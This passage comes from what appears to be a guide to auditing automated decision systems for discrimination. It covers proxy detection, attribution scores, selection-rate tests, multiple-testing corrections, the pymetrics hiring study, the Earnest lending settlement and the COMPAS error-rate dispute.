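Changing one input while holding the others fixed can understate its effect. Weerts and colleagues discuss a model for choosing software engineers that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to university subject. Changing the subject has little effect if experience stays fixed. But computer science students start programming earlier, so studying another subject would also have reduced their experience. Whether to count that indirect effect depends on what the auditor wants to know, and the auditor should report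 whether it was included.

For photographs, it is hard to specify the component at all, because an auditor would need pairs of pictures that differ only in skin colour. A *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction, can show that a model is sensitive to someone's face, but not whether it responds to skin colour or to another feature.

### Proxies made from parts of many inputs

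Datta and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal workings, and can miss many weak proxies that are scattered through a model and powerful only together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved part of that problem for linear regression, where the score is a sum of terms, each an input multiplied by its weight. In their method, a component can contain any fraction of each term, from none to all. An optimisation program then searches for the most influential component whose association with the protected attribute, measured as the squared correlation, exceeds a chosen level.

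One test of the method used a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with this attribute, but a component made from 58 inputs reached 0.85 and substantially influenced the predictions. Deleting only the strongest input would have left nearly all the information about the protected attribute in place.

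Yeom and colleagues also studied the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They built an approximation of it from data on 290,085 people. Its proxies for race were weak, unlike the first model's, and much of the proxy use they found came from one input, gang membership. This doesn't show that the list was fair, because the approximation explained only about 80% of the variation in the real scores, and a model with weak proxies can still learn from biased labels.

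The search also depends on how a model is written. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four seemingly reasonable conditions. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, show a related problem with the rule that a decision is biased only if changing the protected attribute would change the decision. In their German credit data, all the single applicants who wanted a car loan were men. If one lender approved single people who wanted a car and another approved single men who wanted a car, they would approve the same applicants, but only the second lender would count as biased under this rule. An auditor who only checks whether sex appears in the formula would pass the first lender and fail the second.

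### Feature-attribution scores

Many auditors use *feature-attribution scores*, which divide a model's output for one person among the inputs. To compute Shapley values, a popular kind, they start from the model's average output and add the person's inputs one at a time. An input's effect can depend on which others were added before it, so they average its effect over every order.

In the hiring example, the average score for all applicants is 0.30 and a qualified southerner scores 0.48. The Shapley values are +0.27 for being qualified and −0.09 for living in South, which add up to the difference of 0.18. The auditor can use these values to see how much district lowered this applicant's score, even when the model is too complicated to read. But the values contain no information about group, since a qualified southerner from A gets the same −0.09. To identify a proxy, the auditor has to combine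 them with a measure of capacity.

Correlated inputs make the attribution scores unreliable. Suppose each district has its own telephone code and the model uses both as inputs. Training could give all the weight to district, all to the code, or half to each. The three models would make the same decision about every real applicant, but the attribution to district would be −0.09, zero or −0.045. With ten interchangeable inputs, each might receive −0.009, and an auditor who examined only large scores would miss all of them. Some methods also calculate the model's output for impossible applicants, such as people with a northern address and a southern telephone code, although the training data contain no examples of them.

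Correlated inputs can also have large effects that cancel each other out. In the crime model, Yeom and colleagues found one component whose variance was 14.5 times that of the model's whole output, because other inputs offset most of it. Auditors should therefore change related inputs together, such as everything connected with location, and treat individual attribution scores as hints about where to look.

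### Omitted-variable bias

An auditor who has group data can ask where an input's weight came from. When a regression leaves out a relevant variable, the weights on the remaining inputs include part of its effect, which statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*.

Among qualified applicants in the hiring example, the managers hired 72% of northerners and 48% of southerners, so a regression without group gives living in North a weight of 24 percentage points. Adding group reduces that weight to zero and gives belonging to group A a weight of 40 points. The standard formula for omitted-variable bias accounts for the whole change by multiplying the 40-point weight by the difference in group A's share of qualified applicants between the two regions. That share is 80% in North and 20% in South, a difference of 60 points, and 60% of 40 is 24.

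The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a correction in 2011. Developers first train the model with the protected attribute included, so that the other inputs don't gain weight from their correlation with it. When scoring applicants, they replace each person's protected attribute with the population average. Every qualified applicant in the hiring example then scores 0.6, halfway between the 0.8 for A and the 0.4 for B, wherever they live. Two people with the same remaining inputs get the same score, whatever their groups.

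The correction changes nothing in the college example, where a sound practical test produced the labels. Northerners passed more often than southerners within both groups, so district keeps its 24 points even with group in the regression. The correction therefore distinguishes an input that only stands in for group from one that predicts the label independently of group.

But a variable can predict the label without predicting ability. Suppose the managers had disliked southern addresses as such, and had hired 72% of qualified northerners and 48% of qualified southerners, regardless of group. Their records would be identical to the college's, including the group column, and the correction would preserve their prejudice. Only evidence from outside the hiring records, such as the job performance of rejected southerners, could distinguish the two cases.

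### The Earnest settlement

Even a simple scoring system without machine learning can contain a proxy. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement agreed in July 2025, describes a "scorecard" that Earnest, a private student lender, used in refinancing graduates' loans. People chose its inputs and weights because they expected them to predict default. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. It counted toward an applicant's score until 13 September 2017, and a higher score brought a better interest rate.

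The figure describes a college's former students, so an applicant with an excellent repayment record could lose points because other people defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the input was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement includes no figures for the disparity.

The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact or tested the effect of particular inputs. Company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certification. Earnest allegedly designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which would have carried those judgments into the new loan records. Declined applicants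 might not have learned that their college had counted against them, because the list of refusal reasons available to staff did not always include educational factors.

Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking the law. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to:

- test its lending models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
- keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
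- keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any later repayment history;
- stop using college default rates and college rankings as inputs;
- report to the Attorney General on its compliance.

The company could easily have measured this proxy's effect. The government publishes the default rates and the weights were listed on the scorecard, so the company could have substituted another college's rate for an applicant and recalculated the score. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the default rate was a legitimate basis for lending, even if it did predict who would repay.

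### When a predictive proxy is a legitimate reason

An auditor can't answer that question by measuring capacity or use. Datta and colleagues leave it to a human judge, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle". Yeom and colleagues let the auditor declare one input exempt, such as gang membership in a model of shootings, and search for proxies that the exempt input doesn't explain, but someone still has to decide which inputs deserve exemption.

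The law sometimes forbids using a characteristic to make predictions, even if the predictions are accurate. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, although sex helps predict claims. The court also treats the use of some proxies as direct discrimination, which generally cannot be justified. These are criteria "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Pregnancy is linked to sex in this way, as is marriage to sexual orientation in a country that bars same-sex couples from marrying.

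The boundary of this category is uncertain. British courts require everyone whom the criterion disadvantages to have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not, so only men could be disadvantaged. The EU court has been somewhat less strict. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that a statistical association isn't enough, and that the person must be able to say they would have met the criterion, or avoided it, but for their protected characteristic.

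In the hiring example, district would fall well short of this, because a fifth of southerners belong to A. A claimant would have to allege indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify. The same is true of most proxies an auditor is likely to find.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an input a proxy in the first place. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the main answers into three families. They give different results for the two histories of the hiring data:

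| Account | The input is a proxy if | Prejudiced managers | Underfunded college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | It predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute | Yes | No |
| Historical | Past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does | Yes | Yes, if discrimination explains the lack of funding |
| Intentional | The decision-maker chose it because of the correlation | No | No |

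Prince and Schwarcz's definition is statistical. An auditor with group data can test whether an input meets it by adding group to the regression and checking whether the input's weight disappears. Sharma cites a similar definition from the US Federal Reserve and objects that it makes an input's status as a proxy depend on what the model predicts. Hellman objects that the statistical account misses ordinary redlining. A postcode predicts repayment partly through wealth and income, even among people of the same race, so a bank could reject most Black applicants by postcode without using a proxy as defined.

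The historical account covers redlining but is harder to apply to other cases. Suppose the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, and its model learns to charge more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership looks like an obvious proxy for the forbidden information. But people at risk of a disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so the correlation doesn't depend on past discrimination.

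The intentional account comes from US constitutional law. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when about 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it because of its effect on women. Under this account, almost no variable in a machine learning model would count as a proxy, since developers rarely tell a model to look for proxies.

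Hellman thinks all three accounts describe ways people use the word, and that no further fact can show which is correct. The useful question is whether the law should treat a decision based on the input as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes. On one view, people discriminate only when they take the attribute as their own reason for acting. On another, it is enough that the attribute causes the worse treatment, which would include unconscious bias and could include a model's decisions.

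Hellman takes the causal view and believes that race and sex are protected because unequal treatment based on them is especially likely to demean people. An input would then count as a proxy if using it carried a similarly demeaning message. An auditor can't measure that with a regression, and people will disagree about particular cases. Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. In the college example, someone could accept this distinction and defend the practical test, but still object that southerners had such a poor chance of passing it.

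The statistical account is the easiest to apply, but an organisation that relied on it alone could excuse nearly any input with some predictive power of its own. Auditors can reasonably also ask whether the organisation could get the information it wants more directly. The employer in the college example could test applicants instead of relying on district. A lender that can see an applicant's own income and repayment record has a weaker case for using the default rate of others who went to the same college.

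## Comparing selection rates between groups

An auditor can compare selection rates without seeing inside the model, using only each applicant's group and the decision they received. This works equally well for a simple formula, a neural network or a panel of managers. The comparison shows how large a disparity is and whether chance could plausibly explain it.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

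Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B for a particular job. The auditor proceeds in three steps:

1. *Selection rates.* These are 50% for A and 30% for B.
2. *Impact ratio.* Dividing 30% by 50% gives 0.6, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.
3. *Statistical significance.* A two-proportion z-test compares the gap between the rates with the gaps that chance would produce if group made no difference.

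The formula for the test is

*z* = (*s*A − *s*B) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

where *s*A and *s*B are the selection rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together, here 40%. The part below the division sign is the typical size of a chance gap, in this case 4.9 percentage points. The actual gap is 20 points, so *z* is about 4.1.

By convention, a gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96. When selection has nothing to do with group, chance produces a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time. It produces a *z* of 4.1 about once in 20,000 times. According to DCI Consulting, the US agency that oversees federal contractors used z-tests as its main measure in most of its settlements and endorsed a threshold of two standard deviations, which is almost the same as 1.96. DCI also makes the common mistake of explaining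 a significant result as a 95% probability that the finding did not occur by chance. The test is calculated on the assumption that only chance is at work, so it can't measure how probable that assumption is.

Now suppose the employer selects 5 of 10 applicants from A and 3 of 10 from B. The ratio is still 0.6, but *z* is only 0.9, and chance would often produce such a gap. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio makes the difference easy to see. It runs from 0.47 to 0.77 for the larger sample and from 0.19 to 1.86 for the smaller one, which is therefore compatible with a severe disadvantage for B and with a large advantage. (With numbers this small, an exact method such as Fisher's test is more reliable than the z-test.)

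The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule allow for sample size. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantially lower selection rate. But a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider data from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

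### How many applicants a test needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real disparity. If an employer's true selection rates are 50% and 30%, a z-test with 200 applicants in each group will detect a significant gap about 98% of the time. With ten in each group, that falls to about 13%, so a report of "no significant disparity" from the smaller sample is very weak evidence that the rates are equal.

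The number of applicants needed rises steeply when the disparity is small or when the employer selects few people:

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Applicants per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.6 | 93 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | about 390 |
| 5% and 3% | 0.6 | about 1,500 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | about 6,700 |

In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 20,000 applicants in each group, this is true of selection rates of 50% and 49%. Auditors therefore usually require both a low ratio of selection rates and a statistically significant gap before they flag a disparity.

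The ratio alone is also unreliable in small samples. If two groups of 20 people have the same true selection rate of 50%, the ratio falls below 0.8 by chance nearly half the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) gave reasons for caution about the rule, which psychologists and lawyers had by then relied on for more than twenty years.

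### Testing many jobs and groups

False alarms add up across jobs as they do across groups, so 800 tests at the 5% level would produce about 40 by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. It guards well against false alarms but misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and is designed to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the jobs flagged, on average.

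The correction uses each test's *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For *m* tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% ÷ *m*, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags the job it belongs to and every job earlier in the list.

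Suppose an auditor tests ten jobs. Six have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.040, and the other four are above 0.1. Without a correction, the auditor would flag all six. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005, so the auditor would flag only the first two. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the fourth p-value, 0.019, is just within its limit of 0.020, but the fifth and sixth exceed their limits of 0.025 and 0.030, so the auditor would flag the first four.

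Intersectional groups need particular care because each comparison uses the group with the highest selection rate as its benchmark, and the more groups there are, the more likely one is to have a high rate by chance. If eight groups of 50 people each have a true selection rate of 50%, chance will typically put the highest observed rate near 60% and the lowest near 40%. The ratio is then 0.67 and *z* is about 2, so the lowest group fails both tests even though the employer treated everyone alike. Combining groups until they are large enough to test would remove the false alarm, but it could also hide a real disparity. It is safer to keep the groups separate, correct for the number of comparisons and report the confidence intervals.

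### What pooling hides

Suppose the employer in the first example also fills a second job with the rates reversed, selecting 60 of 200 applicants from A and 100 of 200 from B. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6. If the auditor combines the figures for both jobs, each group has 160 selections from 400 applications and the ratio is 1.0.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose one job accepts 50% of applicants from both groups and another accepts 10% of both. If 300 people from A apply for the first job and 100 for the second, while 100 people from B apply for the first and 300 for the second, the employer selects 160 of 400 from A and 80 of 400 from B. The pooled ratio is 0.5. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. The pooled figure might still matter to an auditor who wants to know why so many of B's applicants chose, or heard about, only the second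 job, but it doesn't measure how either selection procedure treats people.

The auditor should therefore start with individual jobs and pool only those with the same procedure, the same cut-off and a similar mix of applicants. When each job has too few applicants to test alone, statisticians can use a method such as the Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the gaps *within* jobs instead of adding up the raw numbers. This avoids the false disparity in the second example, but it would still miss the two opposite disparities in the first because they cancel out.

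### Choosing a cut-off for scores and rankings

A system that produces scores or rankings has no selection rate until someone chooses a cut-off, and the ratio can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, but B's average is half a standard deviation lower:

| Share of A above cut-off | Share of B above cut-off | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
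| 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 16% | 7% | 0.42 |
| 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

A vendor who tested this system with a lenient cut-off could correctly report that it satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though a customer who interviewed only the top few per cent would see a ratio near 0.3.

The auditor should use the cut-off that the organisation applied to real applicants. If recruiters work down a ranked list, the equivalent is the point where they stopped. If the product is not yet in use, the auditor can report the ratio across the range of likely cut-offs. Choosing a single cut-off after seeing the results would let the auditor or the client pick the most flattering one.

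### Four million applications screened by one vendor

The Stanford-led study mentioned in the discussion of scope, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), applied these methods to the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. It covers 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

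Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. The models received only the results of these games, with no names, schools or résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The target label therefore reflected how similarly an applicant played to current employees more than how well the applicant would do the job. The model recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, which was on average 58% of a position's applicants.

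The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers whom it funded confirmed this for seven models. Its own earlier analysis, which pooled all positions, had found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but a different one when they tested each position separately. They flagged a position if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant:

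| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Flagged before correction | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Flagged after Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Group's applications that went to flagged positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
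| Group's applicants who applied to a flagged position | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives 26% and 15% as shares of Black and Asian *applicants*, but in the paper these are shares of their *applications*. The shares of applicants are higher because some people applied to several positions. The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, after leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

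Many of the disparities were large. If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

Stanford HAI explains the pooled result with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The paper's figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Most positions showed no detectable adverse impact on any group, and including them raises the ratio, while only four showed adverse impact on white applicants after correction. Even grouping positions by occupation hid the problem in every field except architecture and engineering, where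 the average ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Those averages cover only eight and ten positions, respectively.

Sex alone made little difference, with 17 positions showing adverse impact on women and one on men after correction. Adverse impact appeared greater when applicants were grouped by both race and sex. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, and the figure for Black men was 35%, compared with 25.9% for all Black applicants. Some of this increase may come from the benchmark, the selection rate of the most selected group, which tends to be higher among many small groups than among a few large ones.

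The study can't explain how game results came to produce racial disparities. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) reports a guess by Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, that behaviour in the games was probably a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana added that the employees the models learned to imitate were probably not very diverse.

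### Rejection from every position

Bommasani and colleagues used the same records to examine whether a shared vendor causes the same *individuals* to be rejected everywhere. They compared how often people were rejected from every position they applied to with the rate expected if each decision were independent. For someone who applied to three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants, the expected rate of rejection from all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. If all three positions used the same model with the same cut-off, that person would get the same result for each.

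Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. As a rough guide, if four independent positions each rejected the average 42% of applicants, all four would reject the same person 3% of the time. The paper's own baseline uses each position's actual rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere significantly exceeded that baseline for every number of applications. The paper's summary reports that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that figure describes about 20 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

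Part of the explanation is that the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to several employers. The company also used 42 of its models at more than one employer, although very few applicants were scored by the same model twice.

Two other factors would produce the same pattern even if the vendor had no effect. Some applicants may be weaker candidates, whom separate employers would also turn down. People who get a job also stop applying, so those who keep failing are overrepresented among people who send many applications.

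For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. Rejection from every company was about as common as it would be if the companies' decisions were independent. But Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing and kept sending them regardless of the responses. Neither alternative explanation could apply to that experiment, so the contrast with pymetrics is weaker evidence than it first appears.

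Because applicants can stop applying after a success, Bommasani and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they chose the models themselves. They ran the game results of 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 of the company's models, including models for jobs these people had never applied for. They then drew models from among those that people with similar applications had faced. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The least successful person was recommended by 52 models. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the people who failed repeatedly would have been good at the jobs.

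Comparing selection rates between groups can't detect the harm done when a vendor's models all reject the same people. If every model rejected the same tenth of group A and the same tenth of group B, every impact ratio would be 1.

### Objections to the pymetrics findings

Only 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm because the missing data left many positions with too few people to test. Their reasoning is sound for the number of people affected, but non-response could still bias the ratios in either direction. Two details reduce this concern. Employers could stop pymetrics from asking, so some of the missing data has nothing to do with individual applicants' choices. The company also asked at the end of the games, presumably before applicants knew their results, which avoids the distortion that arises when rejected applicants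 don't reply.

*The study did not compare equally qualified applicants.* If members of one group were better suited to a position, selection rates could differ even if everyone were treated equally. The researchers reply that US law requires no proof of qualifications to establish a disparity. They are right about the law, but that doesn't explain why the disparity exists. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they fare, which would help explain it.

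The data are old, ending in 2022 when another company acquired pymetrics, and they come from one unusual product. Game results may behave quite differently from résumés or interviews read by a language model, so the study can't provide a figure for hiring software in general. The lesson about pooling still holds for any vendor with many customers, because it follows from arithmetic.

*The study's cut-off may not match what employers did.* Some clients divided applicants into three or five tiers instead of giving each a yes or no, and the researchers did not know whom the employers hired. They argue that a recruiter with 2,404 applications, the average for a position, is unlikely to look at anyone the model did not recommend. If some clients interviewed only the top tier, the disparity in their selections could have been larger or smaller than the one the study measured.

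*Many of the jobs were outside the United States.* Half of the applicants gave no country, and the most common city was London. Bana told Smith that some positions in the company's earlier analysis were overseas and might not have been subject to US law. An unknown share of the 82 flagged positions might also fall outside US law. The disparities in those positions are still real, but a court in another country would judge them by different rules.

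The four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 is only a convention, and the result can depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If an employer accepts 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which passes, yet applicants from B are five times as likely to be rejected. The rule's legal standing is also uncertain because the EEOC plans to repeal the guidelines that contain it. According to the National Law Review, the commission does not expect the repeal to affect how other agencies use the guidelines. The best protection against an arbitrary threshold is to publish both selection rates, the numbers behind them and a confidence interval, so that readers can apply their own standard. The choice of threshold matters less in the pymetrics data because the average gap at the flagged positions was wide.

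### What unequal and equal rates establish

If the ratio is low and the gap is significant, one group did worse at a particular stage and chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause is still unknown. For the model in the hiring example, *z* is 15.5 whether prejudiced managers or an underfunded college produced the training data. Comparing rates therefore could not by itself prove causation, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) would require of plaintiffs from the pleading stage onwards.

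A fair procedure can also fail a comparison of selection rates. In the college example, the ratio is still 0.79 when every certificate holder takes the practical test. Because *z* is 3.5, an auditor would flag the practical test even though everyone who passed it got a job.

Equal selection rates can hide unfair treatment. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 applicants in group A and 700 in group B are qualified. If an employer hires 400 qualified people from each group, both selection rates are 40% and their ratio is 1. But a qualified applicant from group A had an 80% chance of being hired, while one from group B had only a 57% chance.

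## Comparing errors and deciding whether a difference is justified

Selection rates don't measure whether each decision was right. An auditor who knows the actual outcomes, such as who could do the job or who repaid a loan, can compare the system's errors between groups. There are several ways to do this, and they often give conflicting results for the same system.

### Error rates, precision and calibration

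Take a system that predicts some outcome, such as reoffending within two years, and *flags* the people it expects to have that outcome. An auditor can compare four things between groups:

- *False positive rate*: of the people who do not have the outcome, the share the system flags.
- *False negative rate*: of the people who do have the outcome, the share the system misses.
- *Precision*: of the people the system flags, the share who have the outcome.
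- *Calibration by group*: whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group.

A "positive" prediction can help or harm the person it concerns. In hiring it means a job offer, but in a criminal court it may mean detention. To calculate the two error rates, auditors group people by their actual outcomes and check what the system predicted. For precision and calibration, they group people by prediction and check what happened.

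### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. It treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as proof of it. The table combines results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* with rates of reoffending calculated from its counts:

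| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled white defendants low-risk far more often than Black defendants.

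Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded to ProPublica by showing that its scores had *predictive parity*, meaning that defendants labelled higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race (Chouldechova, 2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*). Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data that left too many reoffenders in the file. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year rate of reoffending should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. The precision figures in the table are therefore too high. The error rates barely change, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders.

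### Why equal precision forces unequal error rates

Chouldechova proved that both sides' findings had to occur together. Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend. The tool then wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend (30%), and 90 of the 700 in the second (about 13%).

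- *First group.* The tool flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 350 must be 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. There are 500 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 30%.
- *Second group.* The tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 300 people altogether, 90 of them wrongly. There are 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 13%.

The same steps work for any numbers. If *p* is the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome, then

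false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reached a similar result for scores. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average in both groups for reoffenders and also for non-reoffenders.

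At least one measure of accuracy has to differ between the groups, and the consequences depend on which one. Chouldechova calculated that to keep precision equal and lower Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, though that raises legal problems.

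Better data or a better model may not remove the conflict. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the most accurate model possible will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. This happens in the version of the hiring example with the underfunded college, where an applicant counts as capable if they would pass the practical test. The model selects 400 people from A, of whom 288 are capable, and 100 from B, of whom 72 are capable, so precision is 72% in both groups. But it turns away 48 of the 336 capable A applicants (14%) and 192 of the 264 capable B applicants (73%).

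Equal precision means that the employer gets equally good recruits from each group, but a capable applicant from B is still five times as likely to be rejected. The unequal error rates do not show that the developers did poor work, because no model limited to certificate and district could predict the test result better.

### Who bears each error

An auditor can choose between the measures by asking whom each mistake harms. When a judge uses a risk score to decide on detention, a false positive harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, and a false negative harms a future victim. Precision matters most to the judge, who needs a "high risk" label to mean the same thing for everyone. ProPublica made this point in its answer to Northpointe, saying that the scores might serve judges who use them well but look very different to the defendants the tool wrongly classified.

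To estimate the size of the harm, Chouldechova considers a court that gives the minimum sentence to everyone labelled low-risk and the maximum to everyone labelled high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of twelve months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

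Where a flag brings a benefit, the false negative rate matters more to the people concerned. In a care programme, the false negatives are sick patients who get no extra help, and in hiring they are qualified applicants who don't get the job. In a search for benefit fraud, false positives matter more because they are honest claimants put under investigation. In lending, both the false negative rate and precision deserve attention, because a refusal harms someone who would have repaid, while a loan that the borrower can't repay harms both borrower and lender. Whichever measure the auditor puts first, the report should include the underlying counts so that readers can calculate the others.

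### Errors judged against biased labels

All of these measures compare predictions with a record of what happened, so they are only as accurate as that record. In the original hiring example, with prejudiced managers and a cut-off of 0.5, an auditor might take the managers' past decisions as the correct answers. The model selects the qualified northerners, 400 from A and 100 from B. The managers had hired 320 of those from A and 40 of those from B.

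| | Judged against past hires: A, B | Judged against qualification: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80%, 40% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rate | 13%, 8% | 0%, 0% |
| False negative rate | 20%, 80% | 20%, 80% |

Everyone the model picks is qualified, but it selects 80% of the qualified applicants in A and only 20% of those in B. Its precision, measured against past hires, makes it seem to favour B, because only 40% of the B applicants it picks count as "good" by that measure. An employer who trusted this precision figure might make the model stricter towards B.

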